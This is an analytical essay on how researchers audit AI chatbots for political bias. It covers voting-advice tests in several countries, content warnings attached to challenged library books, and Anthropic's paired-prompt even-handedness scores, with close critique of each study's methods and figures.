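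The models weren't shown the authors' names, so the names can't have affected their choices. In a statistical analysis of those choices, a post's polarisation, topic and toxicity best predicted whether it was selected, while the author's inferred politics added almost nothing to the prediction. On Twitter/X, asking for debate raised the share of posts about news and social issues by 41.8 percentage points. If left-leaning authors in this pool wrote more posts of that kind, a preference for the topic alone would produce a political skew. The study doesn't compare left-wing and right-wing posts of similar topic and quality, so it shows an asymmetry but not how much of it is bias.

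The political labels are another weakness. Language models guessed the authors' politics from their writing, and other language models then chose among posts by the same authors, so both steps may depend on the same cues in the wording.

In November 2026 the same four researchers published a follow-up that removes this problem. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had stated their own politics in a survey. With text alone, left-leaning authors were over-represented by 3.8 points and right-leaning authors by 2.6, while centrists were under-represented by 4.9. (The comparison here is with the posts the models passed over, which makes the gaps about a tenth larger than a comparison with the whole pool would.)

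The advantage for left-leaning authors therefore recurred, but the penalty for right-leaning ones did not. The left's advantage persisted in all three models after controlling for topic, length and tone, while the right's smaller advantage did not persist in any. When the models were also given likes, follower counts and the authors' survey answers, the left's advantage grew to about 8 points and the right's shrank to about 1. The two pools differ in many ways, and the survey panel was older and more centrist than Twitter's users, so neither set of figures is a good estimate for the platform as a whole. The safest conclusion from both sets is that these models favour strongly political posts, and left-wing ones somewhat more than right-wing ones.

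### Voters with a known best match

Audits of voting advice come closer to showing what a chatbot should have picked than a fixed pool does, since the pool shows only the available choices. The voter's opinions and the parties' positions are both on record, so an auditor can work out which party fits the voter best and count how often the chatbot names a different one. The auditor takes the voter's values as given and doesn't have to decide which party is better.

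Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, did this with 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. A survey had recorded each voter's position on taxes, immigration and climate policy on an 11-point scale, and how much each issue mattered to them on a five-point scale. Political scientists had placed seven parties on similar scales. The fit between a voter and party *j* is

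$$C_j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

where $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue *i*, $z_{ij}$ is the party's, and $w_i$ is the importance of the issue to the voter. Perfect agreement scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score.

A voter might stand at 10 on immigration, with importance 5, and at 5 on taxes, with importance 3. Party A stands at 10 and 9, so it scores −(5 × 0 + 3 × 4) = −12. Party B stands at 8 and 5, so it scores −(5 × 2 + 3 × 0) = −10 and is the better match. If taxes had an importance of 2, party A would score −8 and be the better match.

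Gemini 3 Flash, given the same positions and priorities, named the best match for about 68 percent of voters. But it recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29 percent of voters, while the formula recommended it to 19 percent. For Die Linke, a far-left party, the figures were 2 percent and 5 percent. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was another party of the right, the CDU/CSU or the FDP. This skew runs against the usual expectation that chatbots favour the left, although it concerns one model in one country.

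Atkinson and Saproza can't say what caused it. Gemini may have encountered more text about the AfD than about its rivals, placed the parties differently from the experts, or given the issues different weights. The imaginary voter example shows that a small change in the weights can change the answer. The benchmark is also open to dispute, because it covers only three issues and leaves out competence, leadership and everything else people vote on.

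The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes a study in which Danish researchers tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. Danish news sites run "candidate tests", in which parliamentary candidates answer policy questions so that voters can compare their own views with the candidates'. The researchers used candidates' answers to create fictitious voters and asked the chatbots to recommend a party to each one. The candidate's own party is a natural benchmark for each recommendation, though candidates don't always agree with their party.

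The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. All three are right of centre, but so is Liberal Alliance, so the models didn't simply favour the left. The size of the skew is unclear because the announcement gives no percentages.

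The researchers also had the models answer candidate-test questions themselves. The answers fell in the centre or left of centre, near the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative. Neither is among the three parties that the models recommended too often, so an auditor who had measured only the models' lean would have predicted the wrong parties.

Chatbots also concentrated on a few parties in the Netherlands, where the data protection authority compared four of them with two established voting aids before the October 2025 election. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), two parties came out on top in over 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the far-right PVV at 30 percent and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA at 25 percent.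 Voters on either side of the centre were thus likely to get the most prominent party on their side, even if another party was closer to their views.

In Japan, the recommendations were concentrated on one party only for left-leaning voters. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment with 36,300 synthetic voters during a snap election. Changing a voter's position on a single issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 points, while changing gender or region moved them by 7 at most, so the models were matching voters to parties on policy. Yet they sent left-leaning voters overwhelmingly to the Japanese Communist Party, which held about 0.9 percent of lower-house seats, even though several other parties took broadly similar positions on the issues tested. Since no single party was the right answer, a fair chatbot would have spread its recommendations among these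 parties or named all of them. The article attributes the result to the party's free online newspaper, which was available to AI companies while many independent newspapers block the programs that collect text for them.

A Hungarian test also suggests that familiarity matters. The civil liberties group Liberties wrote five sets of beliefs, each exactly matching one party, and ran each set ten times per question type in two AI systems. The systems usually recognised voters who matched Fidesz, the long-governing party, but often misidentified those who matched Tisza, a newer party that later won a two-thirds majority.

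Familiarity can't fully explain the recommendations, however. Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest parties and the Moderates were founded only in the early 2020s, but the chatbots over-recommended the Moderates, and some never put Venstre first.

### Voters who fit neither American party

The United States has only two large parties, so the best match is obvious for some voters and undefined for others. Jan Zilinsky compared the two groups using twelve models. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines* covers the voters who clearly lean to one side. Their self-descriptions ranged from "I am socially and economically liberal" to agreement with a party's positions but not its methods, and each had a conservative or Republican counterpart. Each voter then asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican, with either party named first. The models had to reply with one party's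 name or a refusal.

They refused in 51.4 percent of 1,440 answers. In the other 700 they named the party on the voter's side every time.

Perfect accuracy did not guarantee equal treatment, though, because some models refused one side more often. Each model received 60 requests from Democratic-leaning voters and 60 from Republican-leaning voters. Gemini 3 Flash gave a recommendation for ten of the Democratic-leaning requests and none of the Republican-leaning ones. Mistral Large 3 did so for 37 and 20, respectively. Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more recommendations to Republican-leaning voters. Together, the twelve models gave recommendations for 50 percent of Democratic-leaning requests and 47 percent of Republican-leaning ones. The repeated runs used settings that make answers nearly identical, so ten recommendations from one model may reflect a single quirk.

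In *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, Zilinsky (2026) examined what models recommended to voters who didn't clearly fit either party. Voters who agreed with each party on some things, such as those "economically conservative, but socially liberal", got a Democratic recommendation 42 percent of the time and a Republican one 34 percent. For voters who rejected both parties or called themselves politically homeless, the figures were 27.9 percent and 15.1 percent. Eight of the twelve models had a statistically significant lean with these voters. Six leaned Democratic, while models from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend Republicans.

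The second result is the stronger evidence of bias. A chatbot could reasonably recommend either party to a voter who is conservative on the economy and liberal on social questions, depending on which matters more, so a split of 42 to 34 isn't clearly wrong. But a voter who rejects both parties has given no reason to prefer one, so a fair chatbot would decline to choose or recommend each equally often, not favor one by 1.85 to 1. Guessing from how Americans vote wouldn't produce that ratio, since the parties' national vote shares usually differ by only a few points.

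The lean appeared when the request gave the models little information. An auditor who tested only voters with a clear side would have found no wrong recommendations.

### What this implies for reading lists

A user who asks a chatbot to "recommend a good book on immigration" also reveals nothing about their politics, and knowing their politics wouldn't settle the answer. The best party for a restrictionist voter is a restrictionist one, but the best book for a restrictionist reader may be *Room for Millions*, because it contains arguments that reader hasn't met. An even split is automatically fair for a voter who rejects both parties, but not for a reading list, because books differ in quality. When a voter's best match is known, it largely determines *J*, the justified part of the asymmetry, whereas *J* for a reading list depends on a judgement about every book.

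Perhaps for this reason, direct audits are scarce. There seems to be no published study in which researchers ask chatbots for reading lists on contested subjects, sort the books by political side and compare the result with a baseline. The nearest evidence comes from research on older recommendation software, which suggests books based on other readers' ratings.

That software tends to have popularity bias, meaning it recommends popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. Favoring popular items can also favor other traits those items share. Daniil and colleagues tested nine such algorithms on the book-exchange data without giving them any information about authors' nationality. Six recommended more American authors than the users' reading histories contained, and the same six also recommended unusually popular books. The researchers say political preference might also coincide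 with popularity, but they did not test this.

Kalra and Daniil sorted 5,229 books into 25 themes by description and found that most algorithms amplified the popular themes. Books about wizards exceeded their baseline share under every algorithm, while international literature almost disappeared.

A chatbot learns from text instead of ratings, so the closest equivalent of popularity is how often people write about a book. If chatbots share the bias, a list on immigration should repeat a few famous titles and favour whichever side wrote them. The effect could be large. Suppose each side has the same number of books, but one side's books are discussed more, so that they get 60 percent of all mentions. If a book's chance of recommendation rose with the square of its mentions, that side would fill 69 percent of the list:

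$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69$$

This calculation does not include any political preference. The direction of the skew would vary by subject, and on some subjects it would be opposite to the model's political lean.

Lists of books recommended by chatbots are easy to find but hard to interpret. Five Books' *The Best AI Books in 2026, recommended by ChatGPT* (2026) lists five books on artificial intelligence. They include Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone; *Genesis*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie; and a much less famous book by Niklas Lidströmer, whose inclusion could not have been predicted from its popularity. Two alarming books out of five could be too many, too few or about right, depending on what else was in print, what sold and what specialists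 admired.

An auditor could separate the effects of popularity and politics by pairing politically opposed books with similar sales and numbers of reviews, then comparing how often a chatbot recommends each. If the skew disappeared within those pairs, popularity would explain it. The skew might still be partly unfair, since books become popular through marketing and early luck as well as merit.

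## When a chatbot attaches warnings to a book

A chatbot that recommends two opposing books equally often may still warn readers about only one of them. For example, a chatbot asked about *A Smaller Intake* might reply that the book describes killings at a border, that economists dispute its cost figures, that its author is controversial, and that whether to read it depends on the reader's values. An auditor would count four caveats, but each is a different kind of remark, and some are much better evidence of political bias than others.

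### Four kinds of warning

A content warning is a notice that a book contains sex, violence, drug use or strong language. It is usually weak evidence that a chatbot treats viewpoints unevenly, because books on either side of a dispute can contain such material and anyone can check for it. The evidence is stronger when the chatbot flags the same material on one side only. If a chatbot called a kiss between two men "mature content" but didn't flag a kiss between a man and a woman, it would be warning about a viewpoint.

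A reliability warning is a statement that a book's facts are wrong or disputed. Such warnings can show uneven treatment if the chatbot checks one side's figures more strictly than the other's, but an auditor has to examine the facts before calling a warning unjustified.

Viewpoint warnings, which concern a book's politics or its author's reputation, are the most direct evidence of ideological asymmetry. Every book that takes a side has opponents, so a chatbot could call the author "controversial" when describing *Room for Millions* as easily as when describing *A Smaller Intake*. If it nearly always uses the word for the restrictionist author, the difference needs explaining. There may be an innocent reason, for example if one author has been in the news far more.

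A hedge, such as "it depends on what you're looking for", leaves the judgement to the user. Hedging harms neither side if the chatbot does it for every book. But a chatbot that answers "yes, read it" about one book and "it depends" about its rival has treated them differently, even though it has criticised neither.

Complaints about books often mix these categories. The American Library Association's *Most Challenged Books* records the reasons people gave for asking US schools and libraries to remove books. In 2017 people objected to Khaled Hosseini's novel *The Kite Runner* because it includes sexual violence and because they thought it would "promote Islam". In 2020 people objected to *Stamped*, a book about racism for young readers, because of one author's public statements and what they called "selective storytelling incidents". A chatbot that accurately reports such complaints will repeat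 somebody else's viewpoint warning.

AI-written warnings can also mix the categories, presenting a viewpoint warning as a content warning, and they can be wrong. Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) describes a secondary school in Greater Manchester that targeted more than 130 books in its library and admitted that AI had written the categorisations. The reasons for removing Michelle Obama's autobiography *Becoming* included racism and political themes. For Reni Eddo-Lodge's *Why I'm No Longer Talking to White People About Race*, the reason was "race, discrimination", which is the book's subject. Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Soul Music* got a generic warning that it "may include" sexual material, violence and substance misuse, and a national school librarians' group replied that none of this was true. The list also included *Twilight* and dozens of volumes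 of Japanese comics, so it didn't target only one political side.

The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems* opposes "prejudicial" labels, which include value judgements about a book's themes or its creator's views. The association's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A* extends the objection to a catalogue note reading "contains mild violence", on the grounds that people in any community disagree about what is offensive. That seems too strict for a chatbot, because a catalogue note reaches everyone who looks up the book, whereas a parent who asks a chatbot about violence wants to know. Still, the librarians' objection is a reason for auditors to count unrequested warnings separately from requested ones.

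### Two cases from 2023

Schools began asking chatbots for content warnings soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that described sex acts, and it asked ChatGPT whether each title contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". Willison objected in *An Iowa school district is using ChatGPT* that a model could hardly give a useful answer if it hadn't seen a book's full text. According to K-12 Dive, ChatGPT wrongly identified three books.

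The same year, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked five models for a short justification for removing *The Bluest Eye* from library shelves as unsuitable for children, based on its content rather than its reading level. Toni Morrison's novel about a Black girl depicts child sexual abuse and is among the books Americans most often try to remove from libraries. The researchers put the question to each model 55 times, across eleven settings for how randomly it picks words, and read all 275 answers.

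The models complied about 75 percent of the time. About 31 percent of the answers argued for removal without reservation, and another 44 percent hedged heavily or suggested something milder, such as moving the novel to another section. One model, Llama 2 70B, consistently refused, and it accounts for most of the refusals because it gave a fifth of the answers. Small changes in wording mattered a lot. The smaller Llama model also refused most of the time when the researchers wrote "minors" instead of "children".

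Llama 2 70B's defense of the novel included the false claim that the book "does not contain explicit language or graphic descriptions". A chatbot can therefore mislead readers by leaving out a justified content warning as well as by inventing one.

The experiment didn't measure whether the models treated the two sides differently, because the researchers never asked the same models to justify keeping the book. A model that wrote both cases on request would have been even-handed, even if librarians disliked one of them. All 275 answers were also about one novel, so they are weak evidence of how models would answer about other novels.

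### The challenged-books experiment

Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) ran a much broader test in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*. They chose 200 books that the American Library Association's records for 2000 to 2023 list as formally challenged in an American school or library. A challenge is a request to remove a book or limit access to it, and many challenges fail. The recorded reasons were sexual content for 40 percent of the books, LGBTQ+ themes for 25 percent, race or racism for 20 percent, politics for 10 percent and religion for 5 percent. The set includes *Lolita*, *Gender Queer*, *Beloved* and *1984*.

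For comparison, the researchers chose 200 books from the literary canon and bestseller lists, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Life of Pi* and *The Book Thief*, and matched them to the challenged books by period and genre. As far as the researchers knew, none of the 200 had such a record. They then asked six models 17 questions about each of the 400 books, which produced 40,800 answers. Some questions were plain requests for a summary or a list of themes, while others came from an imaginary parent, teacher or 13-year-old.

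A program searched the answers for set phrases. It recorded a warning if an answer included wording such as "mature content", "explicit" or "contains adult themes", and a hedge if an answer included wording such as "depends on" or "consider whether". The researchers checked a random tenth of the answers by hand and agreed with the program 94 percent of the time.

Outright refusals were very rare, with 30 in total, or 0.07 percent of answers. Challenged books drew 27 of them and comparison books three. Even for challenged books, only about one answer in 750 was a refusal, so an auditor who measured only refusals would have found almost nothing.

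On average, 44.6 percent of answers about challenged books contained a warning, compared with 33.3 percent of answers about other books. All six models included warnings more often for challenged books.

| Model | Warnings, challenged books | Warnings, comparison books | Warning gap (points) | Hedging gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 | 3.1 |
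| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o hedged most, in 19.8 percent of its answers about challenged books, while the other models hedged in 10 to 13 percent. The models wrote almost exactly the same amount about both sets of books. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, fell within the range of the American ones, which counts against the idea that national regulation drives the difference. The answers date from February 2026, when GPT-4o was already an old model.

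The gap varied more between questions than between models. It was largest, at 19.0 points, for a request for a "neutral library catalog note" explaining why the book "has been challenged or restricted in some places", followed by 18.8 points for a request for a lesson plan for 10th graders. A question about the book's most controversial or explicit scenes produced a gap of −1.5 points, meaning the comparison books drew slightly more warnings. Yu and colleagues describe this as an inversion of the effect, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is safer to call it no gap.

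The pattern is clearer if the 17 questions are grouped by subject.

| Subject of the question | Number of questions | Average warning gap (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage readers or school lessons | 5 | 14.7 | 9.7 to 18.8 |
| Why the book is controversial | 3 | 9.6 | −1.5 to 19.0 |
| The book itself, its audience or similar books | 9 | 5.8 | 1.8 to 10.6 |

So an adult who just wants to know what a book is about would see little difference. The gap was 2.7 points when the request was for a plot summary and 5.8 when it was for a recommendation. The difference appeared mostly when the reader was young, which is when sexual content matters most to the people asking.

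The average gap is 9.1 points across questions and 11.2 points across models. These averages should be equal because each question was asked equally often, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. The discrepancy is small and makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the gap exists.

### Do the models exaggerate?

Yu and colleagues argue that the models have learned a stereotype that challenged books contain sex, and apply it too widely. They estimate that about 65 percent of the challenged books and 5 percent of the comparison books contain sexual content, but answers about challenged books mentioned it 87.5 percent of the time, on average.

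To measure the exaggeration, they borrow a formula from economists' work on human stereotypes:

$$m_C = (1+\gamma)\,p_C - \gamma\,p_U = p_C + \gamma\,(p_C - p_U)$$

Here $m_C$ is the share of answers about challenged books that mention sexual content, $p_C$ is the share of challenged books that contain it, and $p_U$ is the share of comparison books that contain it. γ (gamma) measures exaggeration. If γ is zero, the models mention sexual content as often as it occurs. If γ is positive, they overstate the difference between challenged books and comparison books, and if it is negative, they understate it.

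With the paper's estimates, $p_C - p_U$ is 0.60, so the formula becomes $m_C = 0.65 + 0.60\gamma$. Claude mentioned sexual content in about 78 percent of its answers about challenged books, and GPT-4o in about 97 percent:

$$\gamma_{\text{Claude}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.65}{0.60} \approx 0.22 \qquad \gamma_{\text{GPT-4o}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.65}{0.60} \approx 0.53$$

The paper then puts these values back into the formula and notes that the predicted rates, 78 and 97 percent, are close to the observed ones. They have to be close, because the values were derived from the observed rates. The values also depend heavily on the 65 percent estimate, which is based on the challenge records and a manual check of a fifth of the books. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of 60 to 70 percent, and Claude's γ falls from about 0.33 to 0.12 across that range.

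A bigger problem is that the calculation ignores what the models wrote about the comparison books. They mentioned sexual content in 44.5 percent of those answers, although only about 5 percent of the books contain any. The share of books with sexual content differs by about 60 points between the two sets, but the share of answers mentioning it differs by only 43, and by 52 in the model with the widest gap. If exaggeration means making the two sets look more different than they are, the models did the opposite. They mentioned sexual content too often for both sets, by about 22 points for the challenged books and 39 for the others.

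This doesn't fully refute the stereotype, though. The mention rate was already 44.5 percent for the comparison books, so it couldn't have been 60 points higher for the challenged ones without exceeding 100 percent. A fairer test looks only at books without sexual content. Even if every answer about a challenged book with sexual content mentioned it, those answers would supply only 65 of the 87.5 percentage points. The other 22.5 would have to come from the 35 percent of challenged books without sexual content, so the mention rate for those books must be at least 64 percent. The equivalent rate for comparison books is at most 47 percent (44.5 ÷ 95). So the models probably do connect challenged books with sex more than the contents justify, as long as the 65 percent estimate is roughly right. The conclusion would no longer follow if the true share were above about 77 percent, which a check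 of some forty challenged books doesn't firmly rule out.

But a chatbot can mention sex in connection with a book without claiming that the book contains any. Yu and colleagues define a mention as naming or discussing a category, whether or not the book contains it, and they describe no step that removes denials. A parent who asks what to watch for in *Pride and Prejudice* may well be told that it has no sexual content, and that counts as a mention. Such denials could explain much of the 44.5 percent. They might be even more common for innocuous books that people have challenged, because a chatbot may rebut the complaints. One such book is *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins raising a chick.

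The count of warnings may have the same flaw. A search for the word "explicit" would count Llama 2's claim that *The Bluest Eye* contained no explicit language as a warning, even though the claim was a defense of the book.

### Why the experiment isn't a test of political bias

The two sets of books aren't opposite sides of a dispute, so the 11-point gap isn't evidence that chatbots are harder on one side's books. Many of the challenged books concern gay characters or racism, but the gap doesn't show that chatbots are harder on the left, which would be the reverse of the usual complaint.

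Some of the challenges came from people who thought a book was racist. People who complained about *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 2020 cited racial slurs and a "white savior" character, and in 2018 people challenged the *Skippyjon Jones* picture books for stereotyping Mexican culture. The Bible is number 52 in the American Library Association's *Top 100 Most Frequently Challenged Books* for 2010 to 2019. Only about 20 of the 200 challenged books are in the experiment's politics category, and the three that the paper names, *1984*, *Animal Farm* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, don't obviously belong to one party. The comparison books, such as *Jane Eyre*, aren't replies to challenged books such as *Gender Queer*.

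The sets also differ in ways that would justify a difference in warnings. Yu and colleagues write that matching by period and genre holds reading level, complexity and prominence constant. Matching on two traits can't guarantee that, and the sets still differed by 60 points in sexual content. If a parent asks about *Fifty Shades of Grey* and *Great Expectations*, even a chatbot with no political preferences should warn more about the first.

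The question with the largest gap is also flawed because it presupposes that someone has challenged the book. A correct answer about a challenged book lists the complaints, of which "sexually explicit" is the most common, while a correct answer about *Great Expectations* is that it doesn't seem to have been challenged. A perfectly accurate chatbot would therefore show a wide gap on this question without giving any warning of its own. Dropping the question lowers the average across questions only from 9.1 to 8.4 points, so the overall finding doesn't depend on it.

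The study's reliance on keywords is a more serious limitation. The keywords detect content warnings and hedges, but the researchers describe no category for warnings about reliability or viewpoint, which are the most likely to reveal a political slant. A reply could call an author a discredited extremist without being counted as a warning. Keywords also miss tone and emphasis, so one "mature" in a 4,000-character answer counts the same as three paragraphs of warnings. The program labeled each answer's recommendation as positive, neutral or cautious, but the paper reports no comparison of those labels.

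Phan and colleagues use a design better suited to finding political bias. Each pair matches a topic associated with the left with one associated with the right. Their grader compares the framing and word choice of the two answers and records which side any difference favours. To apply this to books, an auditor would need pairs with similar content but opposite politics, such as equally violent memoirs of border life, one by a migrant and one by a border guard. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

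The book lists also contain an error. *The Kite Runner* is among the comparison books, and a footnote says it has faced only isolated challenges and "appears on no ALA Most Challenged list". But it is number 11 on the ALA's list for 2010 to 2019, one of the sources the researchers used to choose their challenged books. According to Banned Books Week's *Banned Spotlight*, it was also in the annual top ten in 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2017.

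Moving one book out of 200 would change the average warning rate by less than half a point. If other challenged books were also in the comparison set, they probably made the gap look smaller than it is. But the mistake shows that the researchers didn't reliably check the comparison books against their own sources. The records are also incomplete, since the American Library Association estimates that 82 to 97 percent of challenges go unreported.

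### Asking for merits instead of faults

In October 2026 a post on the American Library Association's Intellectual Freedom Blog showed how easily a different question can produce the opposite verdict. Texas Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had threatened to cut funding to school districts whose libraries held any of 2,266 books on a list compiled by Recover America, a religious campaign group. Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, calls the list primarily AI-generated. EveryLibrary's *Statement on Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick's "War on Books"* describes a broader mix of sources, including book ratings, databases of challenges, restrictions in prisons and jails, and apparently AI ratings.

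Stroshane took books from the list and asked ChatGPT to "summarize the educational merits" of each. ChatGPT did so even for titles Patrick had objected to most strongly. The published examples include *Let's Talk About It*, a sex-education comic by Erika Moen and Matthew Nolan, and *Crank*, Ellen Hopkins's novel about drug addiction. Stroshane calls the results "a one-for-one rebuttal" of the claim that the books don't belong in schools, and says the question rests on an objective legal standard, since American courts ask whether a book has educational value.

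The demonstration supports Stroshane's main point that a chatbot's verdict on a book depends on the question and shouldn't be mistaken for a neutral finding, but it doesn't support the rebuttal. Asking for a summary of a book's merits presupposes that it has some, just as asking for the catalogue note presupposed that someone had challenged it. ChatGPT might well find educational merits in almost any book, and Stroshane reports no control, such as a book that librarians would reject. The two verdicts also needn't conflict, because a novel can contain explicit scenes and still be worth teaching. It would be fairer to ask for the strongest reasons for and against stocking the book, using the same words for every title.

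People who want books removed have noticed the same tendency too. 404 Media's *The Right Is Using AI Content Scanners* reports on Rated Books, whose reviewers ask AI models whether passages they dislike violate a Utah law on sexual material in schools. One reviewer, Brooke Stephens, told fellow campaigners that AI "generally errs on the side of over-application" and flags passages that Stephens wouldn't consider illegal. This may be because the models tend to find whatever they are asked to look for, although a broadly worded law could have the same effect.

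Some warnings don't depend on the book's text. K-12 Dive describes Bookmarked, a company whose software flags library books for at least 150 Texas school districts. When the article appeared, the software compared titles with online publicity and with lists of books that other districts had banned or that campaign groups had circulated, without examining the books' contents. Yu and colleagues think language models do something similar, learning from news coverage that a title is contested before anyone trains them to be cautious about it. If so, a challenge to a book can generate warnings that lead to further challenges, whatever the book contains. Steve Wandler, Bookmarked's chief executive, is also concerned that districts could keep removing the same titles because of public opinion and old lists. The company planned to release a version in August that would flag books by their content.

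## Whether a chatbot helps both sides equally when asked

Someone who has already taken a side may want a chatbot's help more than its opinion. If one user asks for a speech in favour of admitting more immigrants and another asks for one in favour of admitting fewer, a fair chatbot would presumably write both equally well. The newest scores on the best-known test of this are 99 percent, which Anthropic reported in October 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). When Anthropic introduced the automated version of the test in November 2025, its models scored 94 and 95 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent.

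These percentages are easy to misread, because they depend on how an auditor turns thousands of essays and stories into one number.

### From a topic to a score

To build a matched pair, an auditor starts with a disputed topic, such as how many immigrants to admit. One request might be "write a persuasive essay arguing that the country should admit more immigrants", and the other would have "fewer" instead of "more". The auditor puts each request to the chatbot in a separate conversation, so neither answer can influence the other. A grader then compares the two answers. The auditor repeats this on many topics and averages the results.

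Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* divides 60 broad categories of American politics, such as abortion and police reform, into 150 topics, each with a pair of opposing positions. Anthropic inserts every pair into nine types of task, which makes 1,350 pairs of requests, or 2,700 requests in total. In some tasks, the model has to write an argument, a persuasive essay or a funny story in support of the position. In others, it has to say what research backs the position, how strong the evidence is, or whether the model itself would support it.

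In the 2025 test, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the grader. It read both answers and decided whether one was better or they were similarly helpful. It judged arguments on their evidence and persuasive writing, stories on originality and craft, and explanations on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy.

Like any language model, the grader works with probabilities, and it gives one for each option. Anthropic counts a pair as even-handed if "similarly helpful" gets at least half of the probability, and the score is the share of pairs that pass:

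$$E = \frac{\text{pairs with } P(\text{similar}) \geq 0.5}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This score has no direction. At 95 percent, about 68 of the 1,350 pairs are uneven, but the left might have got the better answer in all 68 or in only 34. To find an asymmetry, an auditor would have to subtract one side's wins from the other's:

$$A_{\text{help}} = \frac{\text{pairs where the left did better} - \text{pairs where the right did better}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

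That gives 5 percentage points if the left won all 68 pairs and zero if each side won 34. The information needed to calculate this is in the grader's choices but not in the headline percentage.

The cut-off can also hide a small advantage that recurs on every topic. Suppose that for every pair, the grader gave a probability of 60 percent to "similarly helpful" and 40 percent to the left's answer being better. The model would score 100 percent, although the grader found some sign of favouritism in every pair.

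### Requests that only look like mirrors

Changing one word in a question doesn't always produce a fair comparison. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot "what research backs up the position that the measles vaccine causes autism?" and then ask the same question with "does not cause". An honest answer to the second question can describe several very large studies, while an honest answer to the first has to explain that the best-known paper was small and that the journal retracted it. A grader who compares how thorough the two answers are may well mark the pair as uneven.

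A few such pairs would change what a high score means. If one side of five of the 150 topics rested on a false claim, and the grader marked every correction as less helpful, a fully accurate model could score no more than 96.7 percent. A model that scored 99 percent would be less accurate, because it would have to support some of the false claims. Anthropic's grader also uses accuracy as a criterion for explanations, which should reduce the problem, but not for persuasive essays or stories.

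Pairs of requests about what a country should do are safer than pairs about what is true, but they can fail too. A funny story in favour of welcoming refugees can gently mock almost anyone, while one in favour of deporting them may end up mocking the refugees. A chatbot that avoids mocking vulnerable people will therefore write the second story more cautiously. Readers would disagree about whether that caution is bias or ordinary decency.

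An auditor could have fact-checkers flag the pairs in which only one request has a false premise, then score those pairs for accuracy alone. The auditor could also show both requests to people on each side and ask whether they would ever make the one attributed to their side.

### Claude's scores in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives detailed results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. (A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model.) Anthropic again used 1,350 pairs, but ran them with and without the system prompt from Claude's website, which tells Claude to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints. The 2025 test of Claude always included the prompt, so it couldn't show how much of the result came from the model's training.

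Without the prompt, the score rose from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5 to 98.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, as the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to 23. Anthropic attributes the gain to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. Refusals also fell, from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The two improvements may partly overlap, because a model that refuses only one request in a pair has usually treated the two sides unevenly.

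Other Claude models released in 2026 scored in the same range. In April, *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gave scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

Claude has probably become more even-handed on these tasks, but the scores may exaggerate the change. Anthropic notes that routine updates to the test have altered older models' results from one system card to the next. The prompts have also been public since November 2025, and Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so it may have been trained on them. A score of 99 percent would leave only 13 or 14 of 1,350 pairs uneven, so the test can barely distinguish between models that score this high.

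The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, tested two of the three models on 36 new pairs, using graders from other companies. One grader passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and the other passed each model on 35. These results are reassuring but weak evidence, because a model that was even-handed on only 90 percent of pairs would still pass at least 35 about one time in nine. The site also complained that the Anthropic pages it checked did not give the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the 99 percent figure.

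### Six models compared

The November 2025 test is older, but it put models from five companies through the same requests. Newer models have since replaced all six.

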